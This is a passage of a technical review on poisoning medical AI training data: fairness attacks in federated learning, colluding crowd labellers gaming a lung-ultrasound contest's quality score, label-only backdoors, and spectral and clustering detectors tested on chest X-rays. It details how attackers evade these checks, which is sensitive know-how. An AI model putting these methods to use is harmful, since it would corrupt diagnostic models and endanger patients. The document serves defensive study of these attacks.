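A hospital in a federation can change only its own labels. If it holds a tenth of the children's pneumonia cases and relabels all of them, $r$ is 0.1 across the federation, and a threshold of 30% becomes roughly 33% for children. The consortium's only children's hospital could do far more damage, since it holds nearly all the relevant labels. If it is honest, though, it is the honest member most likely to lose influence under an aggregation rule that discounts atypical sites. Any other hospital could do more harm by manipulating the model update it sends, and researchers have tested several such attacks on non-medical data.

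The earliest of these experiments, *Attacks on Fairness in Federated Learning* (Rance and Svoboda, 2023), had one dishonest participant estimate the updates the others would send and choose its own to steer the average. The model stayed accurate on two favoured classes of small photographs but failed on almost everything else, so any accuracy test would have exposed the attack. *EAB-FL* (Meerza and Liu, 2024) hid the damage better by changing mainly the parts of the network that contribute little to its answers for the favoured group.

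Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PFATTACK*, attacked federations that were already using methods to treat racial groups equally. Their single attacker retrained the shared model to undo that effect and sent the result in two late rounds. Equal treatment often costs some accuracy, so a participant who cares only about accuracy would have a motive for this. Kasyap, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning*, had the dishonest participant solve

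$$\min_w \; l(w) - \lambda M(w),$$

where $l$ is the ordinary training loss, $M$ is the gap between groups, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the attacker favours a wider gap over a lower loss.

These experiments measure bias in different ways. The opportunity gap is the difference between two groups in the share of patients with the disease whom the model detects, which equals the difference in their miss rates. The parity gap is the difference in the share of each group that the model labels positive. Parity is a poor standard for diagnosis because a correct model will diagnose a larger share of a group with more disease.

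| Experiment | Data | Dishonest participants | Bias | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rance and Svoboda | Small photographs; classes stand in for groups | 1 of 10 | Accuracy on the other eight classes fell from 90% to under 1% | 91% to 19% |
| Meerza and Liu | Celebrity faces, by sex | Each with a 10% chance | Opportunity gap rose from 23 to 41 points | 91% to 88% |
| Gao and colleagues | US census survey, by race | 1 of 51 | Parity gap rose | Did not fall |
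| Kasyap and colleagues | Adult, a US income dataset | 1 of 10 | Parity gap rose from 37.1 to 44.3 points | 70.8% to 72.4% |

Kasyap and colleagues also used four other datasets, on banking, credit, law students and census records. Their headline figure, an increase in bias of up to 90%, comes from a gap that grew from 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points. They divided the increase by the final value, so the figure is a poor measure of the size of the harm.

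The attack was also much less stealthy when participants' data came from different populations. With the Adult data divided by personal attributes instead of at random, one attacker widened the parity gap from 31.4 to 59.1 points, but accuracy fell from 72.3% to 59.6%. Hospitals' patients differ too, so a real attack might be harder to hide than one tested on randomly divided data.

Defences against outlying updates helped only partly. On the randomly divided Adult data, the parity gap under attack was 40.8 points with the median and 41.4 with the trimmed mean, which drops extreme values before averaging. FairFed, which gives more weight to participants whose fairness is close to the federation's average, did no better than FedAvg. FairTrade, which has each participant balance fairness against accuracy during training, did best by a wide margin, with one attacker raising its gap from 2.0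 to 4.9 points. Gao and colleagues report that their attack also got past the median, the trimmed mean and Krum, which keeps the update closest to its neighbours.

A newer rule uses each participant's own opportunity gap. Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026), in *Fairis*, give participant $k$ the weight

$$\omega_k = \frac{\eta - F_k}{\sum_j (\eta - F_j)},$$

where $F_k$ is the gap that the participant reports, between 0 and 1, and $\eta$ is slightly more than 1. With $\eta = 1.01$, two honest hospitals with gaps of 0.10 and an attacker with a gap of 0.60, the attacker's weight is 18% instead of a third. If the honest hospitals have gaps of 0.60 and the attacker 0.50, the attacker's weight rises to 38%.

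In tests with three participants on Taiwanese credit data, the rule cut the weight of an attacker whose accuracy looked normal from 33.3% to 19.8%. But in tests on the Adult data, where the honest participants' models were already unfair, a mild attacker received slightly more than a third of the weight. Trivedi and colleagues also assume that every participant reports the gap truthfully, but a hospital that sends poisoned updates has no reason to do so.

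None of these federated experiments used patient data, and no fairness attack on a medical federation appears to have been published in 2026. *Trustworthy AI for medical decisions* describes poisoning Parkinson's disease data that year, but in a single model without federation. Accuracy fell from 81.5% to 71.1% in its analysis by race, by 6.6 points in the analysis by age, and by 9.4 points in the analysis by gender, so an ordinary test would have caught the attack. The medical evidence for a hidden attack on one group therefore comes from changed labels in pooled data, and applying it to federated hospitals is an inference.

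A model can be fair at every hospital and still be unfair overall. Suppose one hospital has 99 sick men and one sick woman, and another has one sick man and 99 sick women. If the model finds every sick patient at the first hospital and none at the second, each hospital truthfully reports no gap between the sexes, but across both the model finds 99% of the sick men and 1% of the sick women. To reveal such a gap, hospitals can report how many sick patients in each group the model found and missed, and the coordinator can add up the counts before calculating rates. Secure aggregation can keep each hospital's counts private during the addition, but it does not verify whether a hospital reported its counts honestly.

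## Checking labels that come from a crowd

An attacker can change labels without access to a hospital if the project gets its labels from the public. In crowdsourcing, a project sends each image to several people, often strangers working online for small payments, and combines their answers into one label. This saves specialists' time. The usual safeguards work reasonably well against careless or untrained people, but much less well against people who agree on false answers in advance.

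### A contest to label lung ultrasound

*Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling* (Duggan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports one such project, run on DiagnosUs, a phone app whose users compete for cash prizes by labelling medical data. Users classified 2,384 short ultrasound clips from 203 emergency patients as showing no B-lines, discrete B-lines or confluent (merged) B-lines. B-lines are bright streaks that run down from the surface of the lung and are a sign of congestion. Anyone with a suitable phone could take part. In 138 hours, 426 users gave 99,238 opinions, and the prizes cost $1,100 in total.

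Six experts had labelled 393 of the clips. The researchers used 195 of these to train and grade the crowd and kept the other 198 as a test. The remaining 1,991 clips started without a label. The contest worked like this:

1. A user classifies a clip. If the clip can be used for feedback, the app immediately shows its label. Otherwise it just thanks the user.
2. The app calculates a quality score, the share of the user's last 50 feedback clips on which the answer matched the label. The score is zero until the user has answered 25 of them.
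3. An opinion counts only if the user's score is at least 80% at that moment. If a user classifies the same clip twice, the later answer replaces the earlier one.
4. An unlabelled clip receives the crowd's label when one class leads by three votes, or after 15 opinions.
5. The clip then becomes a feedback clip and helps to grade other users.

The filter was so strict that only 114 users ever had an opinion counted, and they supplied 34,363 of the opinions. The crowd's labels matched the experts' majority on 87.9% of the test clips, compared with 85.0% for the average individual expert, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison also favoured the experts, because each expert's own vote helped set the majority used as the reference. When the researchers left out the vote of the expert being judged, the crowd scored 87.4% and the experts 80.8%.

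| Experts' majority label | Test clips | Average expert | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| No B-lines | 138 | 91.5% | 99.3% |
| Discrete B-lines | 36 | 63.9% | 50.0% |
| Confluent B-lines | 24 | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| **All** | **198** | **85.0%** | **87.9%** |

The crowd's overall score was good because of the clips without B-lines. The crowd correctly labelled only half of the clips with discrete B-lines, which matters for a model meant to find early disease. The 87.9% may also overstate the accuracy of the labels the contest produced, because each test clip had about 41 counted opinions, but an unlabelled clip could get its label from three. Duggan and colleagues estimated that seven opinions were enough to come close to the crowd's best performance.

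### What the quality score lets through

The study tested honest error, not collusion. Its filter relies on users who are usually right being trustworthy on every clip, and a saboteur can exploit this by labeling nearly all clips correctly and mislabeling the rest.

A user can get ten of the last 50 feedback clips wrong and still pass. The app showed feedback clips from the three classes equally often, which is a good safeguard against someone who labels every confluent clip "no B-lines", because that user would get a third of the clips wrong and fail. But an otherwise perfect user could deliberately mislabel 60% of the confluent clips and still score 80%. Someone who wanted to mislabel only a few clips would barely lower their score.

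Lying might not even lower a user's score. Users could not tell in advance which clips would affect their score, but they found out right after answering, because those clips brought up a label and the others only a thank-you. The same clip could come up again, and only the latest answer counted. A group could therefore keep a list of the clips that had brought a thank-you and give false answers when those clips returned.

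The most worrying feature is the use of crowd labels as feedback. By the end of the contest, these labels outnumbered the experts' feedback labels by ten to one. If colluders won the vote on a clip, each honest user who later classified it correctly would lose two percentage points, and the app would show that user the false label as a correction. The 114 users whose opinions counted peaked at about 81% agreement with the experts on test clips, so two or three false feedback clips in 50 could be enough to disqualify one of them.

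### Seven votes and a few colluders

Suppose seven people label each image as "disease" or "no disease", and the majority decides. Each honest labeller is right 85% of the time, independently of the others, and colluders always vote for the false label. With $c$ colluders, the label is correct if at least four of the $7-c$ honest labellers are right:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sum_{i=4}^{7-c} \binom{7-c}{i}\, 0.85^{\,i}\; 0.15^{\,7-c-i}$$

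The table compares this with the contest's rule, under which voting stops at a three-vote lead. The last column is for the case where the colluders vote first.

| Colluders | Correct, majority of seven | Correct, three-vote lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.8% | 99% |
| 1 | 95.3% | 97% |
| 2 | 83.5% | 82% |
| 3 | 52.2% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |

One colluder does little harm, but three make the majority vote barely more accurate than a coin toss. The three-vote rule is efficient when everyone is honest because it uses few votes on easy clips. But three colluders who reach a clip first can decide its label before any honest user sees it.

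A prepared group could corrupt the labels most easily at the start of a contest. Nobody has a quality score yet, so the first users to complete 25 feedback clips cast the first votes that count. The group could make up most of these qualified users for a while.

Real crowds are also less reliable than the formula suggests, even without colluders. If 41 people were each right 85% of the time and made their mistakes independently, their majority would almost never be wrong. But the crowd in the ultrasound contest disagreed with the experts on 12% of clips, and the experts had labelled three-quarters of those as having discrete B-lines. Some of the disputed clips may be ambiguous, since all six experts agreed on only about half of the test clips. Either way, honest labellers tend to make mistakes on the same images, so a colluding group has fewer votes to overcome on those images.

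### Estimating who is reliable

Majority voting gives a novice and a specialist equal weight. A project can instead estimate how reliable each labeller is, even without correct answers to compare with. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to do this for patient records, and many later methods build on its model. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) sets out the mathematics in modern form.

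The model gives every labeller $m$ a table of error rates. The entry $A^{(m)}_{jk}$ is the probability that this person answers $j$ when the truth is $k$, so the table can describe someone who spots confluent lines reliably but misses discrete ones. The number $d_k$ is the share of images whose true class is $k$. If $y_{nm}$ is the answer that labeller $m$ gave for image $n$, the probability of all the answers together is

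$$L = \prod_{n} \sum_{k} d_k \prod_{m} A^{(m)}_{y_{nm},\,k}.$$

The inner product runs over the people who labelled that image. The program looks for the error rates and class shares that maximize $L$. It starts from a guess, usually the majority vote, and repeats two steps.

The first step keeps the error rates fixed and calculates how probable each class is for each image:

$$q_{nk} = \frac{d_k \prod_m A^{(m)}_{y_{nm},\,k}}{\sum_l d_l \prod_m A^{(m)}_{y_{nm},\,l}}$$

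The second step treats those probabilities as if they were the truth and recalculates everyone's error rates, along with the class shares:

$$A^{(m)}_{jk} = \frac{\sum_{n:\,y_{nm}=j} q_{nk}}{\sum_{n} q_{nk}}, \qquad d_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n q_{nk}$$

The sums for $A^{(m)}$ cover only the images that person labelled, and $N$ is the number of images. Each round raises $L$ or leaves it unchanged, and the program stops when the numbers nearly stop changing. The starting guess matters because the program may stop at a solution that isn't the best one.

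Suppose the two classes are equally common. A labeller who is right 95% of the time says "disease", and two who are each right 60% of the time say "no disease". The odds in favour of disease are $(0.95/0.05) \times (0.40/0.60)^2 \approx 8.4$, or a probability of 89%, although a majority vote would give "no disease".

The method is useful with honest medical labellers. In *Learning from crowds in digital pathology using scalable variational Gaussian processes*, López-Pérez, Amgad and colleagues (2021) used such error tables for 20 medical students and recent graduates who had outlined tissue in breast cancer images. A classifier trained on their uncorrected labels was competitive with one trained on labels that senior pathologists had made or checked.

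### Why collusion breaks the model

Multiplying the probabilities in $L$ is valid only if the labellers' errors are independent given the true class. If three accounts agree because one person runs them all, the formula counts that person's opinion three times.

Suppose one person controls three of seven accounts and enters the same answer in each. This person and the four honest labellers are each right 85% of the time. Because the three accounts always agree with each other, they often win the vote and seem more reliable than they are. If the estimates start from the majority vote, the first round rates the three accounts at about 92% and the honest labellers at about 82%. The three accounts then outweigh all four honest labellers combined. With enough images, further rounds move the ratings to 100% for the three accounts and about 75% for the honest labellers.

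The final labels are then that one person's answers, and 85% of them are correct, while a majority vote would have got 93% right. A method that improves on majority voting when labellers are honest can therefore do worse when they collude.

Torrance (1994) found the same pattern in a thesis on evaluating diagnostic tests when no perfect test exists. If some observers' errors depend on one another, the model underestimates their error rates and overestimates those of the independent observers.

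Expert-labelled images would solve part of the problem. They would show that the three accounts are right 85% of the time, not 100%, so all seven accounts would have equal weight, as in a majority vote. But the model would still count the three accounts' shared opinion three times. Expert labels help less against a saboteur who answers carefully everywhere except on the target images, because the careful answers earn that person a high rating.

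A project can also look for accounts that make the same mistakes. In the two-class example, if 200 images have known labels, two independent labellers would both be wrong on about five of them (2%), while two accounts submitting identical labels would both be wrong on 30 (15%). Honest people also share mistakes on hard images, so it is fairer to compare each pair with other pairs who labelled the same images.

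### Attacks on reliability weights

*Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks on two methods that weight people by reliability. The crowd's answers were numerical estimates, such as temperatures, rather than classes. The medical equivalent would be a crowd measuring tumour diameters. One of the methods, CRH, repeatedly takes a weighted average of the answers, then gives more weight to people whose answers were close to it.

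The attacker adds false workers and calculates their answers to move the chosen averages as far as possible while staying within the range of the honest answers. On items where they are unlikely to move the average, the false workers answer like everybody else, which raises their reliability weight on the other items. In the experiments, they had higher weights than the honest workers, so a project that checked only the weights would have tended to trust them more.

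In one dataset, 38 workers scored the emotion in 700 short texts from −100 to 100. When 10% of workers were malicious, the attack produced an average squared shift of 93.69 under CRH, so the typical shift was about ten points. The attacker in this test knew every honest answer, and the attack was weaker when the attacker knew only some of them.

Fang and colleagues propose two defences. The first sorts the workers by their answer to an item, divides them into groups, takes a weighted average within each group and uses the median of those averages. This limits the effect of an extreme group, and it works even if the people running the project don't know that an attack is under way. The second measures how much the estimates change when it leaves out each worker in turn, and removes the workers with the most influence. It reduced the error further in the experiments, but the people using it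 have to know that there is an attack and how many workers are malicious, which they wouldn't in a real project.

Both defences weaken as the share of malicious workers grows. When 30% of workers were malicious in a weather dataset, the first defence still left an average squared error of 14.57, a typical shift of nearly four degrees. Nor do the defences apply straightforwardly to diagnoses. With two classes, for example, the median of the individual votes is the same as the majority vote.

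Newer work still mostly uses numerical data. *RDPP-TD* (2025), which concerns measurements collected by mobile phone users, simulated groups in which 20% to 80% of workers colluded. The mean, the median and CRH all failed when the share of colluders was high. Weighting workers by their past reputation worked better, but it helped less when the colluders had good reputations. A quality score based on the last 50 clips has the same weakness.

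### Planting a backdoor with labels alone

Security researchers long assumed that a backdoor attacker had to alter training images. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, showed that changing labels could be enough, and gave crowdsourcing as one of their two main settings. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker trains a model with an ordinary backdoor, using images that carry the trigger, and records how its parameters change.
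2. The attacker searches for labels that would make a new model's parameters change in nearly the same way when it trains on the clean images.
3. The attacker changes the labels on the images for which this search most strongly favours a wrong class.

After 1,000 of the 50,000 labels in CIFAR-10 were changed, adding a faint wave pattern (the trigger) to images of trucks made the model classify them as deer 99.4% of the time. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.8 percentage points. None of the training images contained the trigger, so comparing them with the originals would have revealed no changes. When the trigger was three altered pixels instead, changing the same number of labels gave a success rate of 21%.

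In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) reproduced the attack by changing 3% of the labels, and it succeeded 99.7% of the time. A statistical screen of the finished labels removed the backdoor in one of their four tests, but in the other three the attack still succeeded about 24% of the time.

Jha and colleagues gave the attacker direct control of the final labels, whereas a member of a crowd would first have to win the vote on each image. With seven votes per image, the attacker would need four accounts on each of 1,000 particular images to be certain of the result. Neither study used medical images, and a diagnostic task with only two classes gives the attacker fewer wrong labels to choose from. The attack is still a good reason for a project to protect its labels as carefully as its images.

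### Comparing the practical checks

A project can make collusion harder through the way it hands out work and grades it.

| Check | What it works against | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden expert-labelled cases | Careless labellers, and saboteurs whose targets appear among the hidden cases | Lies about kinds of case that the hidden set lacks |
| Random assignment | Groups that gather on chosen images | Groups that make up much of the crowd |
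| Identity checks | One person with several accounts | Real people who agree to cheat |
| Limits per account | One very active saboteur | An attacker with many accounts |
| Expert review of disputed and rare cases | False labels that win narrowly or affect a small group | False labels on common cases that nobody disputes |

Hidden cases are the most useful of these for grading labellers, if experts supplied the labels and the app does not reveal which cases they are. A contest can still teach its users by giving feedback on a separate set of clips. The choice of hidden cases also matters. In *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features*, Kentley, Weber and colleagues (2023) used DiagnosUs to label features of skin lesions and discarded answers from users who scored below 83% on validation images. In each of these images, either at least three of five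 experts had seen the feature in question or none had. This is a sensible way to find reliable answers, but it measures skill on the clearer images, and a saboteur could label those honestly and lie about the doubtful ones.

An overall score can also miss label changes that target one patient group. Suppose 50 hidden cases include five children, and a saboteur mislabels every child's case but labels 95% of the others correctly. The saboteur's expected overall score is about 86%, high enough to pass, but the score on children is zero out of five. An honest labeller who is right 85% of the time would miss all five about once in 13,000 tries. Scoring each group separately therefore needs few cases, as long as they aren't ones that everybody finds difficult.

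Testing workers before they start is less informative. For *The Accuracy and Reliability of Crowdsource Annotations of Digital Retinal Images* (2016), Mitry, Zutis and colleagues hired anonymous workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk to sort retinal photographs into healthy and unhealthy. In one of their three groups, workers first had to score at least 80% on a training module. The majority of that group then classified only 62.5% of the healthy images correctly. A saboteur could also pass such a test honestly and then give false labels.

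Random assignment does the most to stop a group from concentrating its votes. If ten of 100 labellers collude and the project draws seven at random for each image, the majority is right on 94.5% of the images the colluders target, compared with 98.8% without colluders. If labellers can choose their own images, any four of the ten can decide a label by choosing the same image. Mitry and colleagues asked every worker to label all 84 images, with about 20 workers in each group, so 11 colluding accounts in a group could have controlled every label. Their site also showed workers the majority's answer after each image, which makes it easier for workers to adopt one another's mistakes.

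Random assignment helps only if the 100 accounts belong to about 100 people. Mitry and colleagues allowed each worker to do the task once, but someone with several accounts could still repeat it. DiagnosUs recruited users for the skin study through referrals and social media advertisements, and stating a professional background was optional. A hospital project can be stricter, for instance by accepting only staff and students with an institutional login. Its crowd would be smaller, but about half of the users in the ultrasound study whose opinions counted already had medical experience.

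Limiting the number of images each account may label limits the damage colluders can do. If each label is decided by a majority of seven votes, colluders need four votes per image, or 1,000 votes in total, to guarantee 250 false labels. With a limit of 100 images per account, that takes at least ten accounts, and many more if images are assigned at random. In the ultrasound contest, the users who qualified supplied an average of about 300 counted opinions each, so a limit of 100 would have required a larger crowd or a longer contest.

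Duggan and colleagues suggest accepting labels on which the crowd largely agrees and sending the rest to experts. When at least 80% of the crowd agreed on a test clip, its label matched the experts' 96% of the time. The test covered only honest disagreement, but the rule should also catch many attacks. In the seven-vote example, four colluders always control the majority label, but agreement reaches 80% only if at least two of the three honest labellers make a mistake. That happens about 6% of the time, so experts would see about 94% of the false labels. They would also have to review 28% of the images that nobody had attacked.

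The three-vote rule would undo this protection, because three colluders who vote first produce a unanimous label. A project that uses disagreement as a warning should collect a fixed number of votes on every image, and seven seems reasonable. Experts should also check a random sample of the undisputed labels, in case a larger group has colluded.

For rare findings and small patient groups, experts should review every label, because a few false ones can do serious damage and the extra work is small. López-Pérez and colleagues drew on a study that went further, in which senior pathologists reviewed and corrected all the non-experts' work except ten regions set aside to measure disagreement.

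An expert may have time to check every label in a dataset of a few thousand clips. The six ultrasound experts took 1.7 hours on average to label 393 clips. At that pace, one expert could have labeled all 2,384 clips in about ten hours. A collection as large as MIMIC-CXR would take about 1,600 hours even if each X-ray were as quick to label as a clip, so a project of that size would have to rely much more on random assignment and hidden cases.

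## Screening a shared dataset for poisoned examples

When a dataset is too large for experts to read in full, software can pick out records for them to review. The easiest checks cover where a record came from and whether anyone has changed it since. Statistical methods can then detect some, but not all, kinds of poisoned records that pass those checks.

### Tracing records to their source

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the fingerprint. A hospital can hash every record it contributes, list the hashes in a manifest and sign the manifest with a private key. The team training the model recalculates the hashes before each run. A mismatch means the file changed after the hospital hashed it. The signature also ties each record to a contributor, so the team can remove one hospital's records and keep the rest.

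A US government information sheet on AI data security, available from IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, recommends digital signatures, secure storage and provenance tracking. The NSA's summary of the sheet describes signatures as a way to authenticate trusted revisions. This matters for medical data because experts often correct labels after a dataset is assembled, and each correction needs its own signature. The manifest must also cover the labels, because Jha and colleagues' attack changed only the labels.

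Near-duplicate images can sometimes reveal poison that was in the data before the hospital signed it, which signatures can't do. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) simulated attackers who added patched copies of images to the training set and left the originals in place. This creates pairs of nearly identical images with different labels. Exact hashes miss these pairs because the patch changes the hash, but software can find them by comparing shrunken versions of the images. This comparison won't catch an attacker who alters the originals instead of adding copies, and it will also flag some legitimate pairs, since a patient may have several X-rays in a week and recover between two of them.

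The team can also compare hospitals by the share of each label among patients of a given age, sex or scanner type. Honest hospitals can differ widely, as they did in Zech and colleagues' data, so comparing a hospital's labels with its own discharge diagnoses is more informative. Alternatively, the team can train a model on data from all but one hospital and check where its predictions differ from that hospital's labels. The FeTS team found Site 48 through a similar comparison.

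### Two searches inside the network

The two standard statistical methods examine activations, the numbers that a layer of the network produces for each image. The team first trains a model on the whole suspect dataset. If the model has learned a trigger, poisoned images should produce different activations from clean images with the same label.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for the direction in which a class varies most:

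1. Take the activations $a_i$ of all images with one label and subtract their average, $\bar a$.
2. Stack the results as the rows of a matrix and find its top right singular vector, $v$. This is the direction along which the rows vary most.
3. Give each image the score

$$s_i = \big((a_i - \bar a)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

4. Remove the images with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the attacker could have poisoned, and retrain from scratch.

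The method was tested on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. The target class contained 250 or 500 poisoned images. In most runs, fewer than ten of them remained after screening. In the worst case 57 of 250 remained, but after retraining the attack success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%.

Chen and colleagues' method, activation clustering, looks for a second group within the class. It compresses each image's activations to ten numbers, $z_i$, and divides the images into two clusters, $C_1$ and $C_2$, that minimise

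$$\sum_{k=1}^{2}\;\sum_{i\in C_k}\lVert z_i-\mu_k\rVert^2,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the average of cluster $k$. If the attacker has poisoned less than half the class, the smaller cluster is the suspicious one.

The algorithm returns two clusters even for a clean class, so the project needs a rule for deciding when a cluster is suspicious. The simplest rule is to flag a cluster that is much smaller than the other. But Chen and colleagues saw clean classes split as unevenly as 70 to 30, and they recommend a slower test. The team trains a new model without the suspicious cluster, then uses it to classify the removed images. In nine of ten poisoned classes, the new model assigned at least 90% of the poisoned images to their class before poisoning. For clean clusters, it assigned most images to the class they were already labeled with.

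Both methods can fail when few examples are poisoned. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, tested them on 250 CIFAR-10 images poisoned with a single-pixel trigger. The attack succeeded 89.0% of the time before cleaning, 88.0% after cleaning with the spectral method, and 90.4% after cleaning with clustering. The spectral method had trouble because clean images varied more in some other direction, so $v$ pointed there.

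SPECTRE corrects for this by estimating the average and spread of the clean images with statistics that a minority of poisoned images cannot distort much. It rescales the activations so that clean images vary about equally in every direction, which makes the poisoned ones stand out, and then scores each image. Attack success fell to 0.1%. The method needs an estimate of how many images the attacker poisoned, and *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that it performs poorly when there are many.

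### Both methods on chest X-rays

Tamang tested the two 2018 methods separately and together on PneumoniaMNIST, which has 4,708 training images, and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000. Each dataset had four poisoning rates and five random seeds per rate, for a total of 40 training runs. The attack used the standard method of adding a white three-by-three-pixel square to an image and giving it a false label. On PneumoniaMNIST, the target class was "normal".

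Tamang first converted the spectral scores to ranks within each class, $\hat s_i$, which run from 0 to 1. The clustering flag, $f_i$, is 1 for images in the smaller cluster if that cluster holds at most 35% of the class, and 0 otherwise. The combined score is

$$g_i = \tfrac12\hat s_i + \tfrac12 f_i.$$

The AUROC in the table is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen poisoned image above a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. All figures are averages over five runs.

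| Dataset and share poisoned | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Spectral AUROC | Poisoned images found by clustering | Combined AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST, 0% | 2.9% | 86.6% | – | – | – |
| PneumoniaMNIST, 1% | 98.9% | 86.9% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| PneumoniaMNIST, 5% | 99.9% | 86.2% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| PneumoniaMNIST, 10% | 100.0% | 75.6% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
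| CIFAR-10, 0% | 3.9% | 77.9% | – | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 91.7% | 76.8% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 96.5% | 76.2% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 97.2% | 76.2% | 0.545 | 0% | 0.545 |

The low clean accuracy on PneumoniaMNIST at 10% comes largely from one run, which reached only 46.8% while the other four averaged 82.8%. Tamang could not determine why that run was so low.

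The combined detector had an AUROC of at least 0.996 on the X-rays, but most of that performance came from clustering, and Tamang does not claim that the combination beats clustering alone. A stricter rule, which also required a spectral rank in the top 10% of the class, did worse. In one run with 5% poisoning, clustering found all 235 poisoned images with no false alarms, while the stricter rule found 145. The stricter rule could not have found more, because the target class had 1,449 images and only 145 could rank in the top 10%.

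Ranking within classes also makes the spectral method look weaker than it was, because the highest-scoring images in a clean class get the same top ranks as poisoned images in the target class. Even if the method ranked every poisoned image above every clean image in the target class, its AUROC on PneumoniaMNIST would be only 0.986, 0.941 and 0.900 at the three poisoning rates, and the measured values are almost the same. On CIFAR-10 at 10%, a perfect ranking would give 0.778, so the measured 0.545 reflects a real failure of the method.

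### Why both detectors failed on CIFAR-10

The important quantity is the poisoned share of the target class, not of the whole dataset. Let $p$ be the poisoned share of the dataset and $q$ the target class's original share. The attacker relabels images from other classes, so the target class grows to $p+q$, and the poisoned share of it is

$$\frac{p}{p+q}.$$

| Dataset | Original share of target class | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
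|---|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST | 25.8% | 3.7% | 16.2% | 27.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 9.1% | 33.3% | 50.0% |

At 5% poisoning on CIFAR-10, the poisoned images make up just under 35% of the class, and clustering finds nearly all of them. At 10% they make up half the class, so if clustering separates them from the clean images, neither cluster is small enough to flag.

Tamang's later checks fit this account. In all five CIFAR-10 runs with 10% of the images poisoned, the target class held 10,000 images, half of them poisoned, and the detector flagged none of the 50,000 training images. On PneumoniaMNIST at 10%, where the measured share was 28.0%, it flagged between 466 and 471 of the 471 poisoned images and no clean ones. Tamang still calls the explanation unconfirmed because the checks did not show how the algorithm had divided the CIFAR-10 class before the 35% limit suppressed the result.

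The limit does not affect the spectral method, and Tamang leaves that failure unexplained. The algebra in Tran and colleagues' appendix suggests a cause. Suppose the clean and poisoned images in a class have average activations a distance $\Delta$ apart, and a share $\varepsilon$ of the class is poisoned. The class average then lies $\varepsilon\Delta$ from the clean average and $(1-\varepsilon)\Delta$ from the poisoned one. If $v$ points from one group to the other, typical scores are about

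$$\varepsilon^2\Delta^2 \;\text{ for clean images and }\; (1-\varepsilon)^2\Delta^2 \;\text{ for poisoned ones,}$$

plus the ordinary variation within each group. At a poisoned share of 9.1%, the poisoned images' typical score is 100 times as high. At 33.3% it is four times as high, and at 50% the two are equal. The groups may be perfectly separate, on opposite sides of the average, but squaring removes the sign that tells them apart.

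If this is right, plotting the projections before squaring them would show two humps, and comparing them with a few trusted images from the class would show which hump is the poison. Counting the images in each class might also have exposed this attack, which doubled the number in one class.

A limit of 35% is easiest to exceed in a rare class. If 100 of 10,000 images show a rare disease, an attacker who wants the model to overdiagnose it needs only 54 poisoned images. In a common class, the poison may be too scarce to find. If someone relabels 250 patched pneumonia images in the RSNA dataset as healthy, they make up only 1.2% of the images with that label. Tran and colleagues guarantee that their method separates the two groups if

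$$\Delta^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the most that either group varies in any direction. A share of 1.2% requires $\Delta^2$ to be about 500 times $\sigma^2$, compared with 120 times at 5%. The method can work without meeting this condition, but Hayase and colleagues' results suggest that it often doesn't.

### Beyond small images and a white square

Tamang's square would be about 110 pixels across if the 28-pixel-wide image were scaled up to a clinical image 1,024 pixels wide, and a radiologist could hardly miss it. The experiments used one small network and tested no triggers designed to evade detection, such as Feng and colleagues' frequency trigger. The near-perfect scores on PneumoniaMNIST are therefore good evidence that clustering finds crude patches, but weak evidence that it would find a careful attacker's triggers.

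Tamang also did not test label changes that target one patient group. These are harder to find because the altered records share no trigger. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) tested both methods against a similar attack that added wrongly labelled examples from one subgroup to the training data. The attack cut accuracy in the subgroup by 22.2 percentage points on face photographs. Clustering found all the poison but removed 25.7% of the training set, and the retrained model was still 18.8 points worse on the subgroup. The spectral method found 45% of the poison, and the accuracy drop grew to 29.0 points. On film reviews, it found 13.3% of the poison while removing 15% of the data, no better than deleting records at random.

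A project should therefore not treat a clean result from either method as evidence against this kind of attack. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* suggests a diverse, carefully annotated validation set as a possible way to find it. A subgroup audit needs a similar dataset.

### Honest records from rare groups

Methods that look for unusual records can discard legitimate ones because the patient is unusual. *Fair Outlier Detection* (2020) warns that the majority group tends to define what counts as normal in a dataset, so software may flag minorities more often. In a set of chest X-rays, images from children, from patients with implants, and from the only hospital with an old scanner could each form a small cluster.

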